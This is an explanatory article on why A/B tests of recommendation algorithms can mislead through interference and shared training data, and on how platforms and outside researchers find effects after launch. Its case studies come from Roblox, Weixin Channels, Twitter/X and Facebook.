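Zheng and Zhao describe two cases at Roblox, the online gaming platform where they work. In the first, Roblox redesigned its thumbnails, the small images for content in the recommendation feed, and launched them in two phases to different groups of users. A/B tests before launch showed no significant effect on key measures in either phase, but analyses after launch consistently showed an improvement. Zheng and Zhao suggest that creators updated their images to suit the new format, and that the algorithm then gave more exposure to content that did well in it. In the second case, changes to the ranking objective or to the weights used in training the models produced small gains in tests and consistently larger ones after launch.

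This evidence is suggestive but weak. Zheng and Zhao give no effect sizes or margins of error, and they don't explain how the later analyses separated the effect of a launch from other changes at the time. A test without a significant result may also have been too small to detect a modest gain. The thumbnail explanation is also uncertain, because if creators updated their images after the first phase, a test run between the phases should have detected some of the benefit, unless the two groups of users saw mostly different content.

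Zheng and Zhao worry mainly that this bias favours the old version and leads platforms to reject good changes. The bias can also make a harmful change look less harmful than it is, as in the invented example.

### When the groups compete

Interference can exaggerate an effect if the treatment and control groups compete for something scarce. Suppose a platform boosts half its creators, which raises their average views from 100 to 110 and lowers the other creators' average to 90. The test shows a gain of 20 views per creator. But if viewers don't watch more in total, boosting every creator would leave the average at 100.

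Platforms can't always avoid this problem by randomising viewers instead. *Correcting for Interference in Experiments* (2023) explains that Douyin, the Chinese short-video app, can test some features only by randomising creators, because it can't control which viewers will encounter those features. But many of the metrics important to Douyin concern viewers.

Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, worked with Weixin Channels to measure how wrong such a test can be. Weixin Channels, the video platform inside China's largest messaging app, was considering a new algorithm for choosing promoted videos. For eight days, the researchers divided viewers and creators into three separate markets, with viewers seeing promoted videos only from creators in their own market. One market used the new algorithm, another used the old one, and the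 third ran an ordinary test with half its creators on each.

In the ordinary test, half the creators were assigned to the new algorithm, but their videos received 56% of exposures and reached different kinds of viewers. The ordinary test showed a significant gain on one measure of engagement, while the comparison between the two fully separate markets showed a significant loss. On a second measure, the ordinary test showed a gain, but the separate markets showed no clear effect. Both showed a gain on the third measure.

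A team relying on the ordinary test could therefore have launched a worse algorithm. Zhan and colleagues got much closer to the separate markets' results by modelling how the videos competed for each slot. But they kept the definitions of the three measures confidential, so outsiders can't judge how much damage the mistake would have done.

### Learning from the other group's data

In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) use "symbiosis bias" to mean the error that arises when two algorithms train on each other's data. They studied a 25% test, randomised by country, of an algorithm that boosted recently published content on a large recommender system. Although control countries kept the old algorithm, engagement with recent content was higher in those whose users had tastes similar to those of users in treated countries.

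The likely reason is that users in treated countries revealed which new items were appealing, and the shared model then recommended those items elsewhere. This would make the measured gap smaller than the true effect. The evidence is a correlation between countries, and Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't fully rigorous.

In a simulation the true effect is known, so researchers can measure the bias exactly. Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, simulated a video platform that ranks by

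score = a × predicted chance of finishing the video + predicted viewing time

The new version lowered the parameter a from 10 to 9, which favoured long videos and so added more of them to the shared training data. This changed the model's predictions for both groups. With 1.28 million simulated users split evenly between the two versions, the test misjudged the effect on the share of short videos by an average of 1.8 percentage points. Chance typically moved the result by only 0.2 points, so a team would have been confident in the wrong answer.

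Shared data can even make the worse algorithm look better. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) uses the example of a service that recommends cleaning companies and learns from customers' ratings. A "greedy" algorithm always recommends the company with the best average rating so far. If the best company's first customer rates it poorly, the algorithm may never recommend it again. An exploring algorithm occasionally recommends other companies, so it can correct the mistake, but some of its customers get a bad cleaner.

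When the two groups in an A/B test share ratings, the greedy algorithm benefits from the other group's exploration, while only that group's customers are worse off for it. The greedy algorithm therefore gets better results in the test. After a full launch, nobody explores, and the algorithm can get stuck on the wrong company.

Li and colleagues prove that this reversal occurs when a greedy algorithm is tested against either of two standard exploring algorithms. Within those two families, they also prove that the test picks the right winner when the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much. Real recommender systems are far more complicated, but the result is a good reason to distrust a test of any change that gains clicks by exploring less.

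### Choosing a remedy

No design removes every kind of interference, so a team has to decide which kind its change is most likely to cause.

| Design | Main cost | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training data | Weaker models and extra computing | Shared creators and content |
| Randomise clusters or countries | Wider margins of error | Influence that crosses borders |
| Switch the whole market back and forth | Exposes everyone to the change | Effects that last into the next period |
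| Randomise creators and viewers together | Less content for each viewer | A smaller market than the real one |
| Compare release stages | A slower release | Other events and slow responses |

### Separating the training data

The most direct remedy for shared data is to train each version only on its own group's behaviour. In Si's simulation, this cut the average error from 1.8 points to 0.3 when each group had half the users. But with only 20% of users on the new version, the error was 1.9 points, slightly worse than the 1.7 points with shared data, probably because the new version's model had too little data. Separate training may therefore work worst early in a release.

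A platform can make the comparison fairer by training the old version on an equally small group and leaving everyone else out of the test, but both models would still be weaker than the one it plans to launch. Sigerson and colleagues warn that separating the data can itself create differences between the test and the launch.

Training the two models on separate data also makes the usual margins of error far too narrow. When Si tested two identical versions, separate training produced false alarms in 60% to 94% of tests, depending on the measure, instead of the intended 5%. Models trained on different random samples of data come to behave differently, and the standard formula doesn't account for this.

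Si proposes keeping all the data but weighting each record by how typical it is of the version being trained:

weight = probability that the record came from this version's group / that group's share of users

If the groups are equal in size and a record of someone watching a long video has a 60% chance of coming from the treatment group, the record gets a weight of 1.2 in training the new version and 0.8 in training the old one. In the simulation, this weighting reduced the average error to 0.2 points at both group sizes. It still produced false alarms in 45% of tests on the share of short videos and in about 10% of tests on the other two measures.

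In *BAFF*, Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026) tried a related method on a live system that bids for advertising space. They first trained a reference model on data from two days when it handled all of one advertiser's traffic on one ad exchange. They then compared it with models trained on shared, separate and filtered data. The filter discarded the other model's records from auctions in which the new model would have bid less.

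| Training data | Average cost per click (local currency) |
|---|---|
| Reference, with all the traffic | 19.58 |
| Shared | 9.73 |
| Separate | 10.74 |
| Filtered | 20.02 |

The cheaper clicks count as errors here because the aim was to match the reference. Filtering came closest, but the comparison lasted only three days and the margins of error overlap, so it doesn't show which method is best.

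### Clusters and countries

A team can instead assign whole clusters of similar users to one version, so that people learn about posts and generate training data mostly within their own group. In a simple model by Brennan and colleagues, with two equal groups whose data are equally useful to both algorithms, separating the data removes half the bias. Clustering leaves only the bias caused by learning across clusters, so if 20% of learning crosses clusters, 20% of the bias remains.

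Clustering did less well in a simulation of 100 users and 1,000 items. In the worst cases, an ordinary test exaggerated how often users accepted an algorithm's recommendations by nearly ten times. In the main comparison, all the alternatives to the ordinary test reduced this bias, but clustering reduced it least. Clustering avoided a problem the others introduced, in which too little data or content pushed the estimate too far the other way.

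The main cost is precision, because users in the same cluster tend to behave alike. The margin of error grows by a factor of

√[1 + (m − 1)c]

where m is the number of users per cluster and c is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters. Take clusters of 10,000 users with c at only 0.001. The margin becomes 3.3 times as wide. In the earlier example of the 0.1-point rise in departures, a test with a million users per group would have a margin of 0.13 points instead of 0.04, and would probably miss the rise.

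Countries are convenient clusters because people mostly watch content that is popular where they live. But there are few countries, and an election or national holiday can affect all of a country's users at once. Recent content also spread into control countries, which shows that a shared model can carry what it learns in one country into another.

### Switching the whole market

In a switchback experiment, the platform moves an entire market between the old and new versions, for example on alternate days. Everyone in the market has the same version at any moment, so treatment and control users can't influence each other directly. But yesterday's version can influence today's behaviour. Li and colleagues give the example of a customer who sees a product under one algorithm and buys it after the switch to the other.

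*Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) proves that, under its model of these delayed effects, the error of a standard switchback shrinks no faster than 1/∛T, where T is the number of time periods. Halving the error therefore takes at least eight times as many periods, compared with about four times as many in an ordinary test. Ignoring the data from just after each switch helps considerably, as does correcting for the bias.

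*Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) advises that a switchback design may be unsuitable when delayed effects are large, switching is expensive or the system changes rapidly. Delayed effects, at least, are often large on a social feed. Creators take months to change what they publish, and the sleep-reminder campaign affected viewing for weeks. A switchback also exposes the whole market to an unproven change, the risk a staged rollout is meant to avoid. It is much better suited to measuring quick effects, such as competition for promoted slots, than changes in what creators produce.

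### Randomising creators as well as viewers

The sealed markets at Weixin Channels are a two-sided experiment, in which the platform randomises both creators and viewers. This design suits the example of provocative posts particularly well because only users on the new ranking would see treated creators' posts. If the test ran long enough for creators to adapt, it could detect most of the 25-point effect.

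Sealing off groups of viewers and creators for a test leaves each viewer with less to choose from. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, by separating groups without changing the algorithm. They studied "exploration" content, meaning new or little-known posts for which the platform was still gathering early reactions. Two groups each contained 10% of viewers, but one could receive this content from 70% of creators and the other from only 10%. People in the second group spent 12.3% less time viewing it and completed 19.0% fewer stories. In a smaller market with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, viewing time was 29.8% lower.

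The effects on the whole feed were about a tenth as large, partly because people watched more established content instead. In a real two-sided test, both groups would suffer similar losses, which would largely cancel out in the comparison. But the team would be testing the new version on a worse service than the one planned for the launch.

A huge platform might seem immune, since even 10% of its creators publish more than anyone could watch. Shen and colleagues argue that this depends on how rare outstanding matches between viewers and posts are. If a few matches are far better than the rest, their model predicts

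loss = 1 − p^(1/α)

where p is the share of creators available and α is lower when outstanding matches matter more. The loss doesn't depend on the platform's size. Their data are consistent with this formula but can't rule out others in which the loss shrinks slowly as a platform grows. The formula also underestimated the losses in the 2% market.

With an estimated α of about 15 for viewing time, each group must include 47% of viewers and creators to keep the loss under 5%, so a single test would occupy 94% of the platform. For completed stories, no two-group design could meet the 5% limit. Teams can run smaller tests if they accept larger losses, but platforms that run thousands of tests a year can use this design for only a few of them.

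### Comparing the stages of a release

A staged rollout already produces measurements at several treatment shares, which a team can use to look for interference. Zheng and Zhao recommend including a stage at 50% and checking whether the effect grows as more users get the new version. In the provocative-posts example, the gap rises from 10.05 points at 1% to 12.5 at 50%, which is a warning sign. But extending that trend to 100% gives only 15 points, because it ignores the change in the control group.

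Extending each group's trend separately gives the right answer. The treated users' figure rises from 30.15% to 37.5%, which extrapolates to 45% at full launch. The control users' figure rises from 20.1% to 25%, which extrapolates back to 20% before the release began, so the difference between full launch and no launch is 25 points.

This works because the hypothetical creators respond in proportion to r and nothing else changes. On a real platform, an election between the two stages could raise both figures, and creators might not respond until most of their audience had the new ranking. Each stage also has to last long enough for creators to adapt, which conflicts with the usual aim of rolling out a safe change quickly.

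Li and colleagues propose a simpler check for algorithms that rely on each other's exploration, based on the average outcome across both groups. Suppose users are split evenly, and 80% of those on the new version like their recommendations while 76% of those on the old version do, for an average of 78%. Putting 90% of users on the new version should raise the average to 79.6%. If it falls to 75% instead, the new version may have been relying on the old one's exploration.

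A bad week could also lower the average, so the platform should investigate the warning rather than roll back automatically. The warning may also come late, because a small group on the old version can sometimes explore enough for everyone. The decline would then begin only when the platform removed that group.

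## How are effects found after a change has reached everyone?

A full launch removes the ordinary control group. The platform can keep a comparison group by leaving a holdout on the old version, or create one later by removing the change from a random group. Otherwise it has to compare current data with past data, which works best for sudden faults.

### Holdouts

A holdout continues an A/B test after the launch by keeping some users on the old version. On the invented platform with 10 million users, a 1% holdout would measure weekly departures with a margin of error of about 0.09 percentage points, slightly smaller than in the original 1% test. The team could repeat the comparison for months.

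A team can also withhold everything it launches over six months from one group of users, called a holdout. Comparing this group with other users corrects for luck in the original tests. Suppose each of the team's ideas raises use by 0.05%, chance typically moves a test result up or down by 0.05 percentage points, and the team launches any change that shows a gain of at least 0.1%. The launched changes will show an average gain of about 0.126%, because only results raised by chance reach the threshold. Twenty of them would appear to add 2.5% to use but would actually add 1%, and the holdout comparison would give a figure much closer to 1%.

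However, the holdout gives only one result for all 20 changes. A gain of 1% might come from 20 small improvements, or from 19 improvements that together add 2% and one change that subtracts 1%. To tell these apart, the team could give each change its own 1% holdout, chosen independently. About 18% of users would then lack at least one change, and engineers would have to make the software work with any of about a million combinations of changes.

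Holdouts also deny people the benefits of a change. If a moderation change cuts the share of users who report harassment each month from 1% to 0.9%, about 100 more people in a holdout of 100,000 will report harassment each month than if they had received the change. A team should therefore end a holdout early when the benefit is clear and the harm is serious.

An old recommender system is particularly hard to preserve because it needs fresh training data. The holdout supplies only 1% of the usual amount, and everyone else's data reflect the new version.

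Interference also remains a problem with holdouts. In the earlier example, a 1% holdout would show a gap of about 15 points in provocative posts' share of views, although the launch had raised that share by 25 points.

### Reverse experiments

In a reverse experiment, the platform removes a launched feature from a random group and compares that group with everyone else. Facebook's "minimal integrity holdout" was a reverse experiment despite its name, because it removed quality terms from users who already had them. The method needs no planning before launch, and a team can use it to investigate one suspected change among many.

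A reverse experiment can give a different result from a holdout because people in it have built habits around the feature, which people in a holdout never had. Someone who has relied on notifications for a year may forget to open the app when they stop, even if they would have opened it unprompted had notifications never existed. A reverse experiment measures the effect of removing the feature now, which may differ from the effect of launching it. As in an ordinary test, the first days are unreliable because the change is new to people. Reverse experiments also have the same problem with interference as holdouts.

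### Twitter's holdout and political posts

When Twitter introduced its ranked Home timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users worldwide on a chronological one. This holdout was easier to preserve than most because sorting posts by time requires no model. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021) compared the holdout with a sample of 4% of other users to study which politicians the ranking favoured. The Conversation reported that the holdout had about 11.6 million accounts and the sample about 46.5 million.

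Their measure was

amplification = (share of ranked users who saw the posts / share of holdout users who saw them) − 1

If 3% of ranked users and 2% of holdout users saw a party's posts, the amplification was 50%. A post counted as seen if half of it stayed on screen for half a second.

The researchers followed 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries from April to August 2020. Ranking increased the reach of all the major parties, but in six countries it increased the reach of the largest mainstream right-wing party more than that of its left-wing counterpart. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain, it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Germany was the only country where the difference was not statistically significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

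Yet individual politicians' amplification had no significant link to their party. Both results can be true because a party's reach also depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two parties each have two politicians, who both reach the same 10 people in the chronological feed. Ranking doubles each politician's audience to 20. One party's reach doubles to 20 because its politicians still share an audience, while the other's quadruples to 40 because its politicians now reach entirely different people.

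The holdout could show that ranked and chronological feeds differed, but not why. Twitter had changed the ranking repeatedly since 2016, partly in response to comparisons with the same holdout, so the result combined the effects of four years of changes. Political parties also used the platform differently. Twitter acknowledged that what people saw depended on their own behaviour as well as on the system's design.

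Interference also affected the result, because holdout users saw posts that ranked users had found and shared, which made the two feeds more alike. Huszár and colleagues therefore think their figures probably understate the effect, and they don't present them as unbiased estimates. Some people in the ranked group had also opted out of ranking, which would narrow the gap further.

The system they studied no longer exists, but the pattern continued after the company changed owners in 2022. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues used data from users' feeds before Twitter was renamed X and again found that right-leaning accounts reached wider audiences in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

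### Noticing a sudden shift

Some faults affect the holdout as much as everyone else, for example because they are in code that both versions use. The team then has to look for a break with the past. A simple monitor calculates

z = (today's value − expected value) / usual error

where the expected value comes from the same weekday in recent weeks. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever z is above 3 or below −3, chance alone would trigger it about once in 370 checks. A platform that checks 1,000 measures a day would get nearly three false alarms daily, plus others caused by holidays and news.

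This alarm is slow to detect small shifts. If views of violating content rise by one usual error and stay there, it takes 44 days on average to go off. Engineers can instead keep a running total of the daily differences:

S today = max(0, S yesterday + z − 0.5)

If the alarm goes off when S passes 5, the average delay is about 10 days, without an increase in false alarms. But if the expected value is always based on recent weeks, it gradually absorbs harm that grows over a year. A holdout detects such harm better because its comparison group is from the same day.

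The choice of measure matters as much as the formula. If posts from known spreaders of misinformation make up 0.1% of views, a 30% rise would take them to 0.13%. Total views and time spent would hardly change, so the team has to monitor those posts separately.

### Tracing the shift to a release

After a real alarm, engineers list the changes made just before it. The list can be long, since a platform that runs 10,000 tests a year starts about 27 a day. Engineers can shorten the list by checking which users are affected. For instance, if the shift appears only on Android phones, a change to the iPhone app is an unlikely cause.

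The team can then search the remaining changes with reverse experiments. Suppose 64 changes remain and one of them caused the problem. Engineers switch off half of them for a random group of users. If the problem disappears in that group, the cause is among those 32, and otherwise it is among the other 32. Halving the list six times leaves one change.

This works only if engineers can turn each change off, a single change causes the problem, and its effect disappears soon after they remove it. The cause must also be on the list, and at Facebook in 2021 it probably wasn't.

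### Facebook's ranking fault

The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months* (2022) describes an internal report on what engineers called a "massive ranking failure". In October 2021, engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. Facebook was supposed to demote posts from accounts that had repeatedly shared what outside fact-checkers identified as misinformation, but the system was distributing them instead. Views of those posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide.

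The engineers couldn't find the cause at first. The surge faded after a few weeks, then returned repeatedly until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. They found that Facebook had also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media, which it had recently promised to stop recommending. The fault did not affect the deletion of posts that clearly broke the rules.

Facebook had introduced the fault in 2019, but it had no noticeable effect until October 2021. Neither the company nor The Verge explained what triggered it. An A/B test in 2019 would probably have missed the fault, and a list of releases from autumn 2021 might have included the trigger but not the fault. The surge also came and went, so engineers who switched off some changes during a lull could have blamed the wrong ones.

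The scale of the fault is disputed. According to the internal report, it exposed as much as half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks". Joe Osborne, a Meta spokesman, told The Verge that the company had detected inconsistent demotion on five occasions, which coincided with "small, temporary increases to internal metrics". TechHQ quoted him as saying that the fault affected "only a very small number of views", because most posts are never eligible for demotion.

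These statements can both be true if the larger figure counts every view that passed through the faulty system and the smaller one counts only views of posts it should have demoted. Even a small share of views could be a large number. For example, if posts from the repeat offenders normally received 0.1% of a billion daily views, a 30% rise would mean 300,000 extra views a day. Meta published no count, so outsiders don't know the actual increase.

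### Reviewing an incident

Facebook classed the fault as a level-one "site event", its second most severe category of high-priority technical crisis. After such an incident, a team can write a review to work out where it lost time and what would have shortened the delay.

| Stage | Facebook's ranking fault |
|---|---|
| Introduced | 2019 |
| First noticeable effect | October 2021 |
| Noticed by engineers | October 2021 |
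| Fixed | 11 March 2022 |

Once the fault had a visible effect, engineers noticed it within weeks at most, but took about five months to fix it. More alarms on misinformation would therefore have saved little time, though a check on the demotion system might have saved more. For every post that should be demoted, software can record whether the penalty was applied and raise an alarm when too many penalties are missing. Such a check would show which component was broken, and could work even when little misinformation was circulating.

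The review would not catch every failure of demotion, because Facebook's system applied the penalty to posts with enormous scores and they still topped the feed. Reviewers should therefore also check whether demoted posts lost views.

### X's missing signal

X had a different kind of fault in 2026. Its ranking lacked information it should have used. On 13 July Nikita Bier, then head of product, announced "a small tweak" to show people's posts more often to their mutuals (accounts they follow that follow them back). *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Bier's explanation, "We noticed this data was missing from the algo". As a result, friends had appeared less often in people's replies, which felt "more like a battleground with people you don't recognize".

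Bier didn't explain how X noticed, or when the data went missing. Hutchinson infers that the signal had fallen out of the code, but X may instead have left it out when it rebuilt its ranking. Three users had seen a possible symptom months earlier, in February 2026, when they counted the posts in their For You feeds and found that between 5% and 16% came from accounts they followed. In 2023 the company had said the share was about half. X then released a new ranking model around the start of April 2026. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) reports that X also closed Communities, a section for people with shared interests, that month. Comparing feeds before and after April would not separate the effects of these changes.

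Missing input data may not cause a crash or error message, because the model can still make predictions from its other inputs. An A/B test won't reveal the problem if both versions lack the same data. Engineers can monitor how often each input reaches the model, but only if someone has listed that input as required.

Angry replies had been training X's system to show people more ragebait, so X gave its reply predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). In August, Bier, who had left the job by then, said this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. This is probably the July change that Bier had presented at the time mainly as restoring missing data. The claimed reduction is hard to assess because Bier did not define ragebait or give a comparison with a control group.

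A 15-fold boost can transform a feed. If X applies it to the predicted chance of a reply, a friend's post with a 0.5% chance earns as many points for replies as a stranger's post with a 7.5% chance. Many people welcomed the result, but some soon complained that they saw almost nothing except posts from mutuals and missed finding new things. The effect varied between users. One user who follows about 300 accounts counted 37% of the posts in their feed as coming from those accounts after the fix, up from 27% in April. Others who follow thousands reported seeing almost only posts from people they knew, perhaps because far more such posts were available to show them.

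X's fix was another ranking change, and it too had an unintended effect. A fix needs the same staged release as any other change, unless the harm is too urgent to wait for one. It also needs a guardrail metric for the opposite failure. In this case, that metric could have been the share of views going to accounts a person had never seen before.

### Why a rollback may not undo the effect

Automatic systems can quickly reverse a faulty release, but if it has been fully launched for months, retraining removes its influence on the models only gradually.

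Suppose a model gives each new day's data 10% of the weight in its training and reduces the weight of everything older to match. If the change lasted 30 days, about 96% of what the model has learned comes from that period when the rollback begins. Afterwards,

remaining influence = 96% × (0.9 + 0.1f)ᵗ

where t is the number of days since the rollback and f is how far people's current behaviour still reflects what the model learned during the change. If behaviour returns to normal at once, f is 0 and the influence halves in about a week. If f is 0.5, halving takes about two weeks, because the model keeps recommending what it learned and people's responses partly confirm it. If f is 1, the influence never fades. The sleep-reminder experiment may be a real case of slow fading.

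Engineers can speed this up by restoring a copy of the model saved before the release. However, the old copy was not trained on recent posts or trends, and its next round of training will include data collected while the change was live unless engineers exclude it. To do that, they need logs that record which version produced each view. Excluding a week of data is easy, but excluding six months could leave the model too little recent data to learn from.

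Rolling back a change doesn't return people to their earlier state. Users still follow accounts that the new version recommended, so those accounts' posts remain in their feeds. A publisher that lost half its traffic may have laid off staff. After a moderation error, a platform can restore a candidate's posts, but this does little good if the election is over.

Creators may also keep using tactics they learned under the old incentives. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (December 2026) described new labels in X's public code for posts that push people to reply. A labelled post would earn no points for predicted replies, though the code doesn't confirm that X has switched this penalty on. X had already cut the general reply weight and boosted friends' posts, so the new labels suggest that posts designed to attract replies were still a problem.

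A rollback doesn't always show whether a change caused harm. If the harm continues after the team reverses the change, the change may still have caused it, because models were retrained or users formed new habits while it was live. If the harm stops, the cause may have been something else that ended at the same time. When the harm is mild enough to allow a short delay, the team can first reverse the change for a random half of users. A faster recovery in that half would be strong evidence that the change was responsible. If neither half recovers, the team still can't rule the change out, because both halves share the same creators and possibly the same retrained model.

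## What can researchers outside the platform detect?

Outside researchers can find out what a platform shows people and, with more effort, how that affects them. But they can rarely link an effect to a particular change, because platforms seldom disclose what they changed, when, or for whom. Researchers mainly use four methods.

| Method | What it can establish | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test accounts | How the feed responds to one controlled difference between accounts | The accounts aren't people |
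| Donated user data | What real users' feeds contain | Doesn't show how the content changed the users |
| Browser extensions that reorder feeds | How a ranking designed by the researchers affects people | Doesn't test the platform's own ranking |
| Experiments run with the platform | How a change to the real system affects people | The platform controls the system and decides what to disclose |

### Test accounts and donated feeds

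In a test-account audit, researchers create accounts and use software to operate them. Suppose they set up 40 accounts with a stated age of 14. Half the accounts watch dieting videos for an hour and the other half watch football, and the researchers record what the platform then recommends. The accounts are otherwise identical, so a large difference in recommendations almost certainly comes from what they watched. But the audit can't show how many real teenagers would watch dieting videos for an hour, or what they would do next.

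Studying real users can lead to a different conclusion than studying test accounts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) points out that YouTube viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. A test account that only follows recommendations would miss both routes.

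Data donation avoids this problem because real users give researchers a copy of what the platform showed them. Milli and colleagues used it to audit Twitter's ranking in February 2023. They recruited 806 American adults who said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm chose for each person, while an overlay hid them. At the same time, the researchers downloaded the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, in random order.

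The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
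| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a random tweet from the ranked feed expressed more anger than a random tweet from the chronological feed about 63% of the time. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. The audit found that people liked the ranked feed's political tweets less, which Twitter could not have learned from those usage figures.

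Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, of the 20 or so collected. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards readers' own side fell, while hostility towards their opponents stayed about the same. Giving people what they ask for could therefore make feeds more one-sided, although a platform would have far more than 20 tweets to choose from.

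Every participant supplied both feeds, so differences between people can't explain the results. The results are harder to generalise because the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and their feelings about single tweets may not have lasted. The algorithm had also influenced the chronological feed by affecting whom people followed and perhaps what those accounts wrote.

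Repeating the audit would now be harder. It used Twitter's API, which lets software download data from the platform. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that X, formerly Twitter, withdrew free access for academics in 2023, and that a year later Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers widely used to track posts.

### Reordering hostile posts on X

An extension can also change a feed before the user sees it, so researchers can run a randomised experiment without the platform's help. Tucker and Allen (2025), in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, explain that testing the causal effect of a platform's features in the real world generally requires the platform's cooperation, which it rarely gives.

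Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used this method on X in the summer of 2024, during the American election campaign (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024). The figures here come from the 2024 preprint, and Science published a later version in 2025. The extension intercepted the "For You" feed and sent it to a server, where a language model checked political posts for eight kinds of content, such as hostility to the other party and support for political violence. Posts with at least four of these counted as hostile and made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

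The researchers ran two parallel experiments. In one, they moved hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds. In the other, they added hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds, because they did not have access to all the posts on X. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds kept their original order. Participants used X as usual for three days before the changes began, and the changes lasted a week. The table compares treatment with control, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

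| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards (0–100) | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Anger while using the feed (0–100) | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness while using the feed (0–100) | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

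Both intervals for warmth nearly include zero, so neither result would be convincing alone, but they are stronger together because opposite changes to the feed moved feelings in opposite directions. Piccardi and colleagues equate the effects to about three years of change in Americans' feelings about the other party, but two degrees on a 100-degree scale is a small shift. The differences in anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey, and the study didn't test whether the change in warmth lasted.

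The experiment found no significant effect on use of the platform. However, people whose feeds contained fewer hostile posts had 1.49 sessions a day, compared with 1.53 in the control group. A real fall of that size (2.6%) would worry any company that used sessions as a guardrail metric, and the experiment was much too small to rule it out. Participants also had to use X in a browser on a computer, so the results may not apply to people who use it on phones.

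### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Unlike the extension, which tested a ranking made by researchers, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's own. X lets users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so the researchers randomly assigned people to a setting and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The survey company YouGov recruited active American users, and 4,965 completed the study. Before it began, 76% of them used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one.

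The experiment could therefore measure both the effect of switching the algorithm on and the effect of switching it off.

| Outcome | Switched on (percentage points) | Switched off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
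| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects in the "on" column are statistically significant, and none in the "off" column are. About three times as many people took part in the "off" comparison, so a small sample doesn't explain the difference. On an index of all the political questions, switching the algorithm on moved opinion 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The estimate for switching it off was close enough to zero to rule out an equally large move back.

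To learn why, Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to donate the first 100 posts from each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feeds and 17.1% of the algorithmic ones. Between the chronological and algorithmic feeds, the share of posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. People who switched the algorithm on began following more conservative activists. After the experiment, even their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched it on.

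This would explain why turning the algorithm off had so little effect, since people still followed the accounts it had led them to. Reverse experiments have the same weakness. But the explanation isn't certain, because people who had chosen a chronological feed before the study may react differently to an algorithm, and the researchers could correct only for characteristics they had measured.

Neither switch affected how people felt about the opposing party, although the extension experiment had changed those feelings within a week. The two results are compatible, because the extension removed nearly all hostile posts, while switching feeds changed many kinds of content at once. The shift in political opinions seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, and it was measured under X's 2023 algorithm, which the company has since replaced.

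### The 2020 election experiments

Working with a platform gives researchers much larger samples and records of what people did. Natalie Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the academics who worked with Meta on the 2020 American election experiments, according to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023). UT Austin also reports that Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and that the academics had the final say over what they published.

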